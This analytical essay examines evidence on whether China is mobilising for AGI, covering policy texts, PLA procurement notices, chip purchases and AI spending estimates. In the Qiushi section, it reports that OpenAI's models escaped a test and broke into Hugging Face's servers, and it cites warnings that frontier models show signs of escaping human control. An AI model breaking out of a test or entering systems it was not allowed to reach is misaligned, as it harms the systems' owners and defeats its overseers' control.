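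Their point about investment is the strongest because it concerns resources, but a secret project might leave no sign that two outside researchers would notice. Their evidence about advisers is weaker, since advisers do not make the decisions. They also cite an April 2025 law that promises private firms better protection as a signal of looser state control. The law is weak evidence about AGI, because a government can protect private companies and still hire them for a crash programme, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project.

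Johnson made the opposite case for the Jamestown Foundation in October. According to Johnson, AGI was an implicit aim of the 2017 plan and of Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo, which urged scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones". City and provincial governments took up the term from 2020, and by August 2025 the State Council had built the goal into AI Plus. Johnson mainly argues that deployment and frontier research support each other. Deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give China control over the technology it depends on. A government may well pursue both, so evidence of deployment does not count against its pursuit of frontier research.

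That argument is sound, but most of Johnson's national texts do not show that AGI is the aim. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018. The article quotes 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) from the 2017 plan but later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using those words. The phrases it quotes from the AI Plus opinions do not use them either, and concern agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises". To connect these texts to AGI, Johnson argues that the party's expression "new generation AI" has included general intelligence since 2017. If so, every Chinese AI policy is an AGI policy, and no official text could count against the thesis. The local evidence is better because it shows real tasks and bodies, although these belong to cities. Beijing has an institute devoted to AGI, and in April 2025 a Shanghai notice divided AGI into subfields such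 as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

The debate changed in 2026 because Chinese companies released models that surprised many observers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot's later release of Kimi K3 sent Z.ai's shares down 40% in two days (Fortune, 2026). A later article in The Wire China argues that observers were surprised because they had misread Beijing's interest in deployment as a sign that China was "not AGI-pilled", slang for not believing that AGI is coming and will matter enormously.

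This is a fair criticism of anyone who inferred from AI Plus that Chinese laboratories had given up on the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has spoken publicly of wanting to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But like DeepSeek's earlier success, the new models are poor evidence that the state has redirected resources to AGI. A rivalry in which one start-up's release cuts another's value by two-fifths also looks nothing like central command of a few favoured projects.

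The three positions are more compatible than they sound. Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and the central government supports them and has now put general AI into a national plan as something to explore. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could no longer write that it is absent from the national agenda, but they would still be right that the leadership has set no target for it. If the government were mobilising openly for AGI, the plan would probably include a responsible body or a date. The clause is roughly what ordinary support would produce, so it is evidence against open mobilisation. It is almost no evidence about a secret project, because planners would leave that out.

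### The *Qiushi* warning

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, printed the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan. Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

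*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the words for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Qing probably meant the stronger sense, because the rest of the sentence concerns a threat to human survival, which an ordinary burst of progress would be unlikely to pose.

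An earlier text helps to show what was new in Qing's November essay. Zhong Yan's commentary appeared on the journal's website in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two pieces share a long passage, word for word, about building systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response and keeping AI under human control. That passage is evidently an approved formula, so it reveals little about either writer. But the two pieces present the warning about survival differently. Zhong attributed it to Musk, and set Musk and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton against the sceptic Yann LeCun. Qing stated it without attribution, and in the print journal. Eleven days later the website reissued that part of the essay with the sentence unchanged, so it was probably not an editor's oversight.

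The essay is therefore good evidence that senior party editors regard loss of control as a respectable concern. The government's AI safety framework also includes a warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers who had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic researchers were warning about.

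Qing's essay is much weaker evidence of what Xi or the Politburo believes. Qing also had a diplomatic case to make. He praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, newly established in Shanghai, and attacks unilateral export controls, and the claim that no country can manage the danger alone supports both positions. He mildly proposes that countries share safety technology, leave room for innovation, draw red lines and begin cooperation on easy subjects such as disaster relief. He does not ask anyone to slow down. A government with these fears could race to control the technology first, or it could hold back. Still, the essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese elites see AI only as a tool for factories.

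Xi Jinping spoke about AI risk at the World AI Conference in July, but what officials do next will be more informative. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one contributor suggested watching whether such signals lead to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry.

### When a word disappears

A policy can also continue when officials use its name less, as military-civil fusion (MCF) probably did in China. To find out whether a policy has ended, an analyst should list what it consisted of and check each part. For MCF, that means the offices that ran it, the funds, the rules that let private firms bid for defence work, and the contracts. The policy may have ended if the contracts have stopped too, but not if they continue under another name.

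The American change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" is a useful comparison because it happened in public. Federal agencies had the same programmes the day after Trump's order as the day before, but Chinese reactions still varied. The foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Mei Yang, cited earlier, saw a national project behind it. The scholar Jiang Yuhao dismissed the new name, saying it would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

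### An American call for a Manhattan Project

The same four steps work on American texts. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Out of context, the recommendation reads like the announcement of a sprint project.

The commission's rank is the first reason for doubt. Congress created it in 2000 to study relations with China, and although the newsletter Hyperdimensional describes it as well respected in Washington, it can only advise. The AGI programme was the first of 32 recommendations, and MeriTalk reports that the commission wanted the Pentagon to play a part. But it gave no specific investment strategy, as a Reuters report in ThePrint observed, and one commissioner, Michael Kuiken, later said that it had more or less left the contracts with AI companies to the executive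 branch. So the recommendation had a task and the outline of a body, but no budget and nobody with the power to start. A Chinese analyst who cited it as proof of American mobilisation would have been wrong. (The later Genesis Mission is a real government programme, but for AI in science.)

*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, examines the commission's evidence about China. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found no evidence for this claim in the commission's 793-page report. It mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

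Lovely also found technical mistakes, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as a model. The commission's definition of AGI mixed two different standards, describing systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These errors suggest that few AI specialists checked the text, but they do not bear on what China is doing. Lovely's own argument from the 2017 plan is not conclusive either. Lovely took the plan's target of 1 trillion yuan by 2030 as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition because it was only a little above market forecasts for China's AI industry, but a revenue target is a poor guide to a government's research aims. Lovely did not claim that China was *not* racing, only that the commission had failed to show that it was.

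The nearest thing to a reply came when two commissioners spoke to Axios (2025), though neither mentioned Lovely. Kuiken said that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was ahead. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about complacency than about too little regulation. This is an argument for precaution and deserves an answer as one, because waiting for proof can be dangerous. But it is not evidence about China, since it would apply equally well to any rival and any technology. It also leaves out the possibility that an American crash programme would itself start a race with China.

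The pseudonymous writer Gwern pressed that last point in a comment that Lovely reprinted, asking what the United States would do with the extra year if it reached AGI a year before China. Gwern also passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, who had met officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 and found no interest in an AI arms race. Hsu's account is more credible because it goes against his usual view, as he had long told Americans that China was about to overtake them. But it was one visitor's account, and it came before DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

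### The Soviet cybernetics scare

Lovely compares the commission's claims to the false alarm over a "missile gap" around 1960. The cybernetics scare of the same years is a closer parallel, because American analysts drew their conclusions from Soviet enthusiasm for computers. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes it in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009).

Cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in 1948, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Soviet critics at first denounced it as a pseudo-science. After Stalin's death, reform-minded scientists took it up and broadened it to cover almost any use of computers. In October 1961 a council of the Soviet Academy of Sciences published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, and the Communist Party included cybernetics in its new programme. Newspapers called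 computers "machines of communism". The scientists proposed a network of computer centres to collect data from the whole economy and plan it automatically.

The CIA set up a special branch to study the threat from Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 its head, John J. Ford, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's home, but news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk. Five days later, during the missile crisis, the White House adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy of an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics". He warned that "we are finished" if Americans kept neglecting the subject, and that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries.

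The alarm lasted for years. In 1964 CIA analysts reported that a site had been chosen for the system's Moscow centre and that architects were drawing up plans. In 1966 they listed 350 computer centres that might join a national network, and a CIA survey that year described a "programmed evolution" of cybernetics under the academy's council.

Soviet memoirs and later research revealed a much smaller project. The Moscow institute that was supposed to design the system had a few rooms and no computer when it opened in 1963. It received its first computer, which was slow and unreliable, in 1967, and installed it in a local high school because the institute still had no building. Its first "network" joined two computers. The whole republic of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The defence ministry was building its own network but refused to share it with the economists, saying that the ministry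 got all the money it asked for and the economists got none. Other agencies delayed the reform with reviews and reorganisations because computerised planning would have taken power from the officials who planned the economy. *Ruling the World* (Gerovitch 2009) describes how the grand vision entered official doctrine while the practical projects failed.

The most enthusiastic texts came from an academic council campaigning for a reform, and Gerovitch concludes that the CIA mistook the council's hopes for government policy. The analysts needed to ask who had been given the task and the money. Ranking the texts by authority would not have prevented the mistake, because few Soviet documents had more authority than the party programme.

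President Kennedy had his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, assemble a panel of experts, among them the economist Kenneth Arrow and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Arrow judged that Soviet work on mathematical planning went no further than what American corporations were already doing. Simon later recalled that the panel had called the CIA's document a fairy story, and that American AI research would have got all the money it could use if the panel had found a real danger. In 1964 Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to look for the results of its "cybernetics binge", and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

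## Reading military procurement notices

Procurement notices often show who has the task and the money, which the CIA's analysts of Soviet cybernetics failed to find out. When a Chinese military unit wants software, it publishes what the software must do and by when, and later it may publish the supplier's name and price. A notice is better evidence of what the unit wants than a speech is, because the unit expects to pay for what it describes. But each notice concerns a single purchase, and most mistakes come from generalising from one purchase to the whole armed forces.

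### From request to award

The PLA publishes notices to attract bidders, including new ones. It opened a weapons procurement website partly to help private companies enter the defence market, according to International Business Times' *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*.

A unit may first disclose that it intends to buy something (采购意向公开). It then issues an open tender, a procurement announcement or a request for quotations, which typically sets out technical requirements, a delivery date and conditions for bidders. CSET's researchers call all of these requests for proposal (RFPs). Sometimes an outside agency runs the bidding, which lets more people see the details. The South China Morning Post reported that the PLA had disqualified one such agency for fear of leaks (*China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks'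 of leaked secrets*). After choosing a winner, the unit publishes a winning-bid announcement (中标公示) that names the winner and up to three bidders and usually gives the price. If the unit deals with only one supplier, it publishes a sole-source announcement (单一来源采购公告) instead.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposal | A unit wanted something | Whether anyone could supply it |
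| Award notice | The unit chose a supplier, often at a known price | Whether the supplier delivered |
| Photographs, exercises, observed flights | Troops have the product | How many units have it and how well it works |

The most common error is to treat a request as a fielded system. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post that it could not find out whether anyone had supplied them. State media had already shown armed robot dogs made by Unitree in military drills, but those pictures do not show that anyone filled this order.

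The evidence is more complete for Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that reports no state ownership. It won six of the AI-related contracts in the CSET data, and the PLA Rocket Force has flown the company's TB-001 drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan, according to McFaul and colleagues. The flights prove that the drone is in service, which the contracts alone would not have done.

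### How researchers build a dataset

Nobody can read every PLA notice, so researchers filter them. For the study of award notices that CSET published in September 2025, McFaul and colleagues took six steps:

1. They searched notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "neural network" and "swarm".
2. They compared the project titles with a list of AI-related words and a list of unrelated ones, such as "canteen".
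3. They gave each notice to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with a written definition of "AI-related".
4. They accepted the result if the word lists and the model agreed. If not, a person decided.
5. They had the model extract the title, price, winner and other bids, and checked a sample by hand.
6. They looked up the owners of each organisation that had won more than once, and credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent.

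The second step uses some very broad words. A title counts as AI-related if it contains "data", "software", "server" or "analysis", and as unrelated if it contains "equipment", "communication" or "construction". Some titles contain both kinds of word. One of the larger contracts the study describes, worth $5.1 million, was for the "construction" of a "big data" information system.

Disagreements between the word list and the model do little harm if a person settles them. The greater risk is that both wrongly accept a notice, because nobody would then check it again. This could happen with a notice for an ordinary database, since the definition covers anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, as well as the collection and processing of data. Relevant notices could also be missed, because those without any of the keywords never reach the model. The team describes its data extraction as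 accurate but gives no error rate, which could be estimated by hand-checking a random sample of accepted and rejected notices.

Cruder keyword searches return more irrelevant notices. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army*, by the data company Datenna, counted 1,617 procurement announcements since 2020 under the words for "smart" (智能) and "intelligence" (智慧). Many concerned building security, including a project called "Wisdom Rock" to guard the premises of the People's Armed Police. Chinese sellers, like sellers elsewhere, attach "smart" to all kinds of products. CSET's list of unrelated terms at least removes smart classrooms and smart libraries.

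The last step, crediting contracts to parent organisations, can change the ranking of suppliers. It reduced the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks near the top with 92 contracts, but 44 of its affiliates were bidding, and its well-known Institute of Automation won only five. The academy's institutes would look like minor suppliers if they were listed separately.

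### Who leads depends on the measure

The finished dataset contains 2,857 award notices. They name 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more. Prices appear in 2,090 of the notices and add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year, so these contracts are perhaps a thousandth of it. (CSET's 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning* tried to estimate the PLA's total spending on AI from an earlier set of contracts.)

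The researchers sorted only the 338 repeat winners into types. In the table below, the number of state-owned firms, their contracts and the value per organisation are calculated from the study's other figures.

| | State-owned firms | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat winners | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | About 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total of known prices | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
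| Average known price | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Known value per organisation | About $6.1 million | About $0.8 million | About $0.4 million |

Nontraditional vendors, the firms that report no state ownership, won the most contracts, but state-owned firms won the most money. Among individual organisations, the old defence establishment won most often. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and the state electronics group CETC won 90, while iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20. A journalist could truthfully write that either private or state firms dominate the PLA's AI purchases, depending on the measure used.

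The number of contracts is the better measure of how widely the PLA looks for suppliers, while their value is better for judging whom it trusts with large projects. The value data are incomplete, however. Prices are missing from 36% of the research institutions' contracts, against 21% or 22% for the other two groups. The three groups' totals also add up to only $387.1 million, because the remaining $148.4 million went to organisations that won only one contract and that nobody classified. If all of these were nontraditional vendors, that group's total would be about $249 million, slightly more than the state-owned firms'. That is an extreme assumption, but one-time winners are probably smaller and newer than average, so the real gap in money may well be narrower than the published one.

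### Growth and win rates

The dataset lacks a set of notices from January to April 2023, so McFaul and colleagues compared only the last eight months of each year (which they call seven). The number of AI-related awards rose from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in May–December 2024. They print this as an increase of 16%, but it is 20%:

(1,249 − 1,039) ÷ 1,039 = 0.202

Dividing by the later number instead gives 16.8%, which is probably how the mistake arose. The value of the contracts rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, and the printed increase of 12.5% is correct.

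The 569 notices left out of the comparison date from the first four months of the two years. If nearly all of them are from 2024, comparing full calendar years instead of matching months would show growth of about 75%, most of it caused by the gap in the collection.

The study concludes that the PLA "significantly expanded" its buying of AI, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from these figures. The number of notices can rise by a fifth without buying rising by as much. China introduced new regulations on competitive bidding for military equipment in 2024, according to SecurityWeek. Such rules can lead units to publish notices for purchases they would once have arranged privately. Units may also have started calling ordinary software intelligent because AI was in fashion.

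Showing that AI is taking a larger share of military purchasing requires a figure for all purchasing, and even the number of notices is uncertain. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Datenna, however, advertised a database of about 850,000 PLA procurements, which equals only about five weeks of notices at that rate, so the two sources are presumably counting different things.

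The study's figures on competition are weaker than those on growth. Nontraditional vendors won 764 of the 1,254 contracts they are known to have bid for, or 61%. Research institutions also won 61%, and state-owned firms 63%. The researchers suggest that these similar rates challenge the belief that state firms face little competition.

These rates are too high because a notice names only the three most competitive bidders. Suppose a small firm bids for ten contracts. It wins two, comes third once and finishes fourth or lower seven times. The notices record three bids and two wins, a success rate of 67%, when the true rate is 20%. Sole-source announcements also raise the rates, because their only candidate always wins. The calculation covers only organisations that had won at least twice, which raises the rates further by leaving out firms that bid often and never won.

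The paper acknowledges that its bid data is incomplete but still draws a conclusion from the similarity of the three success rates. That conclusion is safe only if the missing losing bids are spread evenly across the types of firm. If small firms bid mostly on cheap contracts that attract many bidders, their true success rate could be far below that of the state firms.

### What the PLA asks for

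Requests for proposals (RFPs) reveal more about a military's purposes than contract awards do, because the buyer has to describe what it needs. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from 2023 and 2024. It focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers.

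One PLA unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and tools for swapping people's faces on film. Other requests were for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, algorithms to calculate satellite orbits, and software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings. Many of the maritime requests would help the PLA find American ships and submarines.

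Other notices are mundane. Units asked for fog and tide forecasts, translation from Ukrainian, and gates that read number plates. One security system was to have over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another buyer wanted a tool to inspect phones and check payment records for signs that their owners had been gambling, possibly to monitor the PLA's soldiers.

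Probasco and colleagues included doubtful cases. In some requests about space, they could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and the word they translate as "target" (目标) can also mean an object that a sensor detects. Many cyber requests did not mention AI techniques. Including such cases is defensible in a survey of what the PLA might be interested in, but it makes "more than 9,000" a loose upper estimate of the PLA's requests for AI on the open platform in those years.

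Most of the requests had relatively small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers infer that the PLA is buying prototypes and expects some to fail.

They also declined to count the requests by technique or military task, because some gave too little detail and others covered several tasks at once. Leaving out the counts was better than giving falsely precise ones, but it means readers cannot check claims such as the PLA's "persistent focus" on watching the sea, or measure whether that focus grew between 2023 and 2024. Coding a random sample, and letting one notice count under several headings, would have solved much of the problem.

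The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, does not show how often the PLA found suppliers for what it wanted. One project can produce several requests, sole-source awards may have no public request behind them, and the award data has a gap in early 2023.

### Experiments or mobilisation?

The CSET study of award notices is subtitled *How the PLA Mobilizes Civilian AI for Strategic Advantage*. In a later Foreign Affairs article, the researchers called the breadth and pace of the PLA's tests remarkable, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But mobilisation concentrates on a few efforts, so breadth is closer to its opposite. Spreading contracts averaging a quarter of a million dollars across some 1,560 suppliers looks like a large organisation trying out a new technology in many places at once.

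The short deadlines of three to six months could be a sign of urgency, but they are also normal for small software jobs. Many of the notices also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest AI companies. A military in a great hurry would probably have dropped that rule.

The PLA also punishes suppliers it might be expected to need. NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* reports that the PLA suspended several elite defence universities for misconduct in bidding for simulation modules and data algorithms. It also reports that one of the PLA's regional commands banned the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Mechanics for three years. NTD is hostile to the Chinese government, so its account needs confirmation. If it is right, the PLA was putting clean procurement ahead of some AI projects.

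All of this suggests that the PLA is only experimenting, but less strongly than it seems to, because a researcher would see thousands of small trials in open notices even if the PLA were also buying successful systems in bulk. Secret projects do not appear on the platform, and state firms have long received major weapons contracts without competition. According to McFaul and colleagues, a firm that completes a public contract may also gain access to later invitation-only contracts. If a prototype works, the large order that follows may therefore not appear in open notices.

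The pattern is probably a little more likely under state support than under mobilisation, so it should change a judgement only slightly. Stronger evidence of mobilisation would be a rising share of purchases for AI while other categories shrank, or a series of notices in which units cancelled other projects and gave AI as the reason.

### Notices that name DeepSeek

After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, military buyers began requesting its models by name. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of such notices over six months of that year, while Reuters counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News. They probably used different search methods or inclusion rules. Both totals are tiny compared with the traffic on the procurement platform.

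The individual requests are more informative than the totals. McFaul and Bresnick describe several from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack". In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Other requests concerned propaganda, "psychological attack" and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles.

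Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that the Jamestown Foundation found. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a firm in Shanxi province whose computers run mainly on Huawei's processors. The foundation suggests that private firms respond faster than state ones and that traditional suppliers cannot meet the demand. Faster response alone would be enough to explain this pattern, and the notices do not establish that traditional suppliers are falling short.

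These notices are good evidence that parts of the PLA want commercial language models for real military tasks, but poor evidence that the state has mobilised DeepSeek. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a contractor can build one into a product without the company's help. The same models spread through Chinese companies and government offices during 2025, and military units may just have wanted what others were using. The Jamestown Foundation also judged that adoption was still at an early stage, and some military researchers complained that the models gave unstable or overaggressive tactical advice.

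### Notices that name American chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the Chinese military still requests them in procurement notices. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which it planned to use with DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A request in July 2024 was for 10 million core-hours of computing time from a supplier that could offer Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

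WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 named particular chips. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records, and the A800, a reduced version made to comply with the first export controls, appeared in 70. The H100 appeared in 58 and its reduced version, the H800, in 17.

WireScreen's 2026 press release is titled *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*, but some of the records are of failed tenders. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same figures more carefully, as 540 occasions on which units and military academies "sought out" specific models. A model name may also be shorthand for a level of performance. WireScreen describes one request as being for "A100-class" servers, which a different chip might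 satisfy.

Searches of procurement notices can also understate a military's access to chips. WireScreen found that buyers often asked for servers from approved Chinese brands that contained American chips, so a search for foreign suppliers would miss those chips. A unit that rents computing time, as one did under a framework contract worth 20 million yuan, buys no chips.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* reviewed attempts by universities with military ties to obtain the newer H200. It could not establish whether any had succeeded, and it found no sign that the universities were seeking large numbers of the chips.

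The dispute with Nvidia centres on quantity. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The notices show that PLA units do want them, but McFaul and Bresnick concede that they cannot tell how many are in use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo responded to the reports by saying that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the notices mention.

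Whether Rizzo's answer is good depends on the goal. Sixteen chips are irrelevant to a state trying to build AGI. Even the largest contract WireScreen found, a cluster of 474 machines that the National University of Defense Technology bought for about $55 million, would contain fewer than 4,000 chips at the common eight per machine. But a laboratory can run DeepSeek's smaller models and do useful weapons research on sixteen H100s, so small purchases matter a good deal for military AI.

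The same cluster shows how averages can mislead. Its price equals about a tenth of the total in the CSET award data and exceeds the known value of all the awards the research institutions won there. One or two contracts of that size, if hidden or missed, could change the impression that purchases are small and experimental.

A mobilising government would probably ration scarce chips. WireScreen instead describes 374 suppliers, some of them shell companies with one employee, and buyers who faced shortages and failed tenders. The units in these records seem to have been buying chips for themselves, which suggests that nobody above them was allocating chips to them, though the most important projects may have received theirs through secret channels.

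### When notices disappear

Readers usually cannot check the documents that these studies rely on. *China's Military AI Wish List* quotes RFPs that are no longer online. Because the RFPs are sensitive, Probasco and colleagues quote them without citations and invite readers to contact the team with questions. Costello (2026) publicly summarises WireScreen's findings in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, but the company releases the full study only on request.

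In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China told data providers to restrict foreigners' access to information including company registrations, patents and procurement documents, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ChinaTalk. American research was apparently one of the reasons. The newspaper named CSET among the think tanks whose reports had alarmed Beijing, as CSET acknowledged in *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese*. CSET researchers wrote in TIME that press coverage linked the restrictions partly to studies of the PLA's efforts to obtain American-designed chips. CSET had published one such study, *Silicon Twist*.

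Disappearing notices are weak evidence of a secret programme. Brussee, a researcher at Leiden University, calls the blocking of foreign readers a "Reverse Great Firewall" and traces it to individual offices deciding for themselves what to block. Leaders press officials to improve cybersecurity, and the officials' evaluations depend on it. A province's notices may therefore vanish because its administrators are nervous, not because it has more to hide.

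Removal can also be less complete than it looks. When five disciplinary notices disappeared from the PLA webpage that listed them, NTD could still find individual notices through the site's search function. An analyst should search both the site and web archives before reporting a deletion.

Blocking distorts measured trends in the same way as the missing months of 2023. If access tightens, researchers will find fewer notices even if purchases do not fall, and the most sensitive notices will probably disappear first. The PLA might then seem to be losing interest in deepfakes just as its interest became serious.

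Researchers can limit the damage by saving a dated copy of every notice when they collect it. If publishing the copies is too risky, they could deposit them with a university library that lets other scholars verify quotations. They could also compare collections, since CSET, WireScreen, Datenna, Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation all gathered PLA notices from overlapping years. A request found in two separately gathered sets is unlikely to be a mistranslation or an invention, and notices found in only one would give a rough idea of how much each collector missed.

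## Estimating how much is being spent

Contract notices record single purchases, but to judge whether a state is mobilising, an analyst also needs to know roughly how much it spends on AI in total and whether that money is being taken from other programmes. China publishes no total for AI spending, and American totals vary widely with the definition used, so researchers piece together estimates from several funding streams.

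### Five streams of money

| Stream | Why a count may be too high | Why it may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Defence budgets | Researchers count whole drones and ships as AI, or requests as spending | Secret programmes; AI inside larger weapons |
| Research grants | Applicants describe old projects as AI | Relevant work that never mentions AI |
| State guidance funds | Targets pass for cash, and ten years' money for one | Local funds that outsiders have not found |
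| Local subsidies | Cities announce central money as their own | Cheap land, power discounts and tax relief seldom appear as spending |
| Private capital spending | Data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers | Many private firms publish no accounts |

Double counting is easy with guidance funds, which are public investment funds that put in some government money and seek the rest from private investors, large companies and state-owned firms. Suppose Beijing gives a province 100 million yuan, the province puts it into an AI fund, and the fund invests it in a start-up. The same 100 million yuan will appear in the central budget, the fund's accounts and the start-up's press release, and a researcher who adds them together will report 300 million. Private money is double counted in the same way when a researcher adds the value of an AI company's computing contract to what a cloud company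 spends on chips to fulfil it.

Relabelling is harder to detect. The Pentagon's definition of AI is broad enough to include autopilots, which are decades old. This is partly why estimates for the same year can differ several times over. Bloomberg Government found that the Pentagon planned to spend $4 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, while other analyses put its AI spending that year at between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion. To check for relabelling, an analyst can trace a programme back through earlier budgets. American budget lines have code numbers, which often stay the same when the name changes.

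Spending figures can also cover different time periods. Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. That appears to be a total for several years, so comparing it with one year's budget would be misleading.

### How $628 billion becomes a few billion

In 2018 the American general VeraLinn Jamieson estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, the source of the estimate is unclear. Jamieson had not said that the money was public or for research, but commentators compared her estimate with the Pentagon's $4 billion research budget and concluded that China was far ahead.

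Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, tested such claims for CSET. Their treatment of guidance funds shows how far an announced sum can shrink:

1. They found 48 funds that might plausibly invest in AI, with targets totalling $628 billion.
2. Public reports suggested that guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, which left $209 billion.
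3. They assumed that the funds invested a fifth of their capital each year, as the national chip fund did. That was unusually fast, and gave about $40 billion for 2018.
4. They assumed that AI's share was about twice its share of state research programmes, which gave $2–8 billion.

The result is about 1% of the announced total, even though Acharya and Arnold chose generous assumptions throughout. A second team, at the Science & Technology Policy Institute in Washington, estimated an upper bound of $6 billion for the same year.

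Little of this money pays for research. The funds buy shares in companies, often large established ones, and also finance industrial parks. A fair comparison would therefore add venture capital to the American total. Many funds invest over as long as ten years, so money raised in 2018 may still be reaching companies in 2026.

### CSET's ceiling for 2018

Acharya and Arnold estimated research spending separately. They began with the Chinese finance ministry's figures for science, then used two grant programmes to guess how much went to AI. They put AI at 1–3% of basic research and 3–10% of applied research and development. This gave an estimate of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian AI research in 2018.

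The military estimate is much weaker because China does not publish its defence research budget. The ministry reported 308.8 billion yuan of science spending without saying what it was for. Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of it was military, which they considered highly unlikely, and that 60% of it was research. They then borrowed AI's share from the civilian programmes and widened it to between 1% and 10%:

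308.8 billion yuan × 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 19 billion yuan, or $2.7 billion

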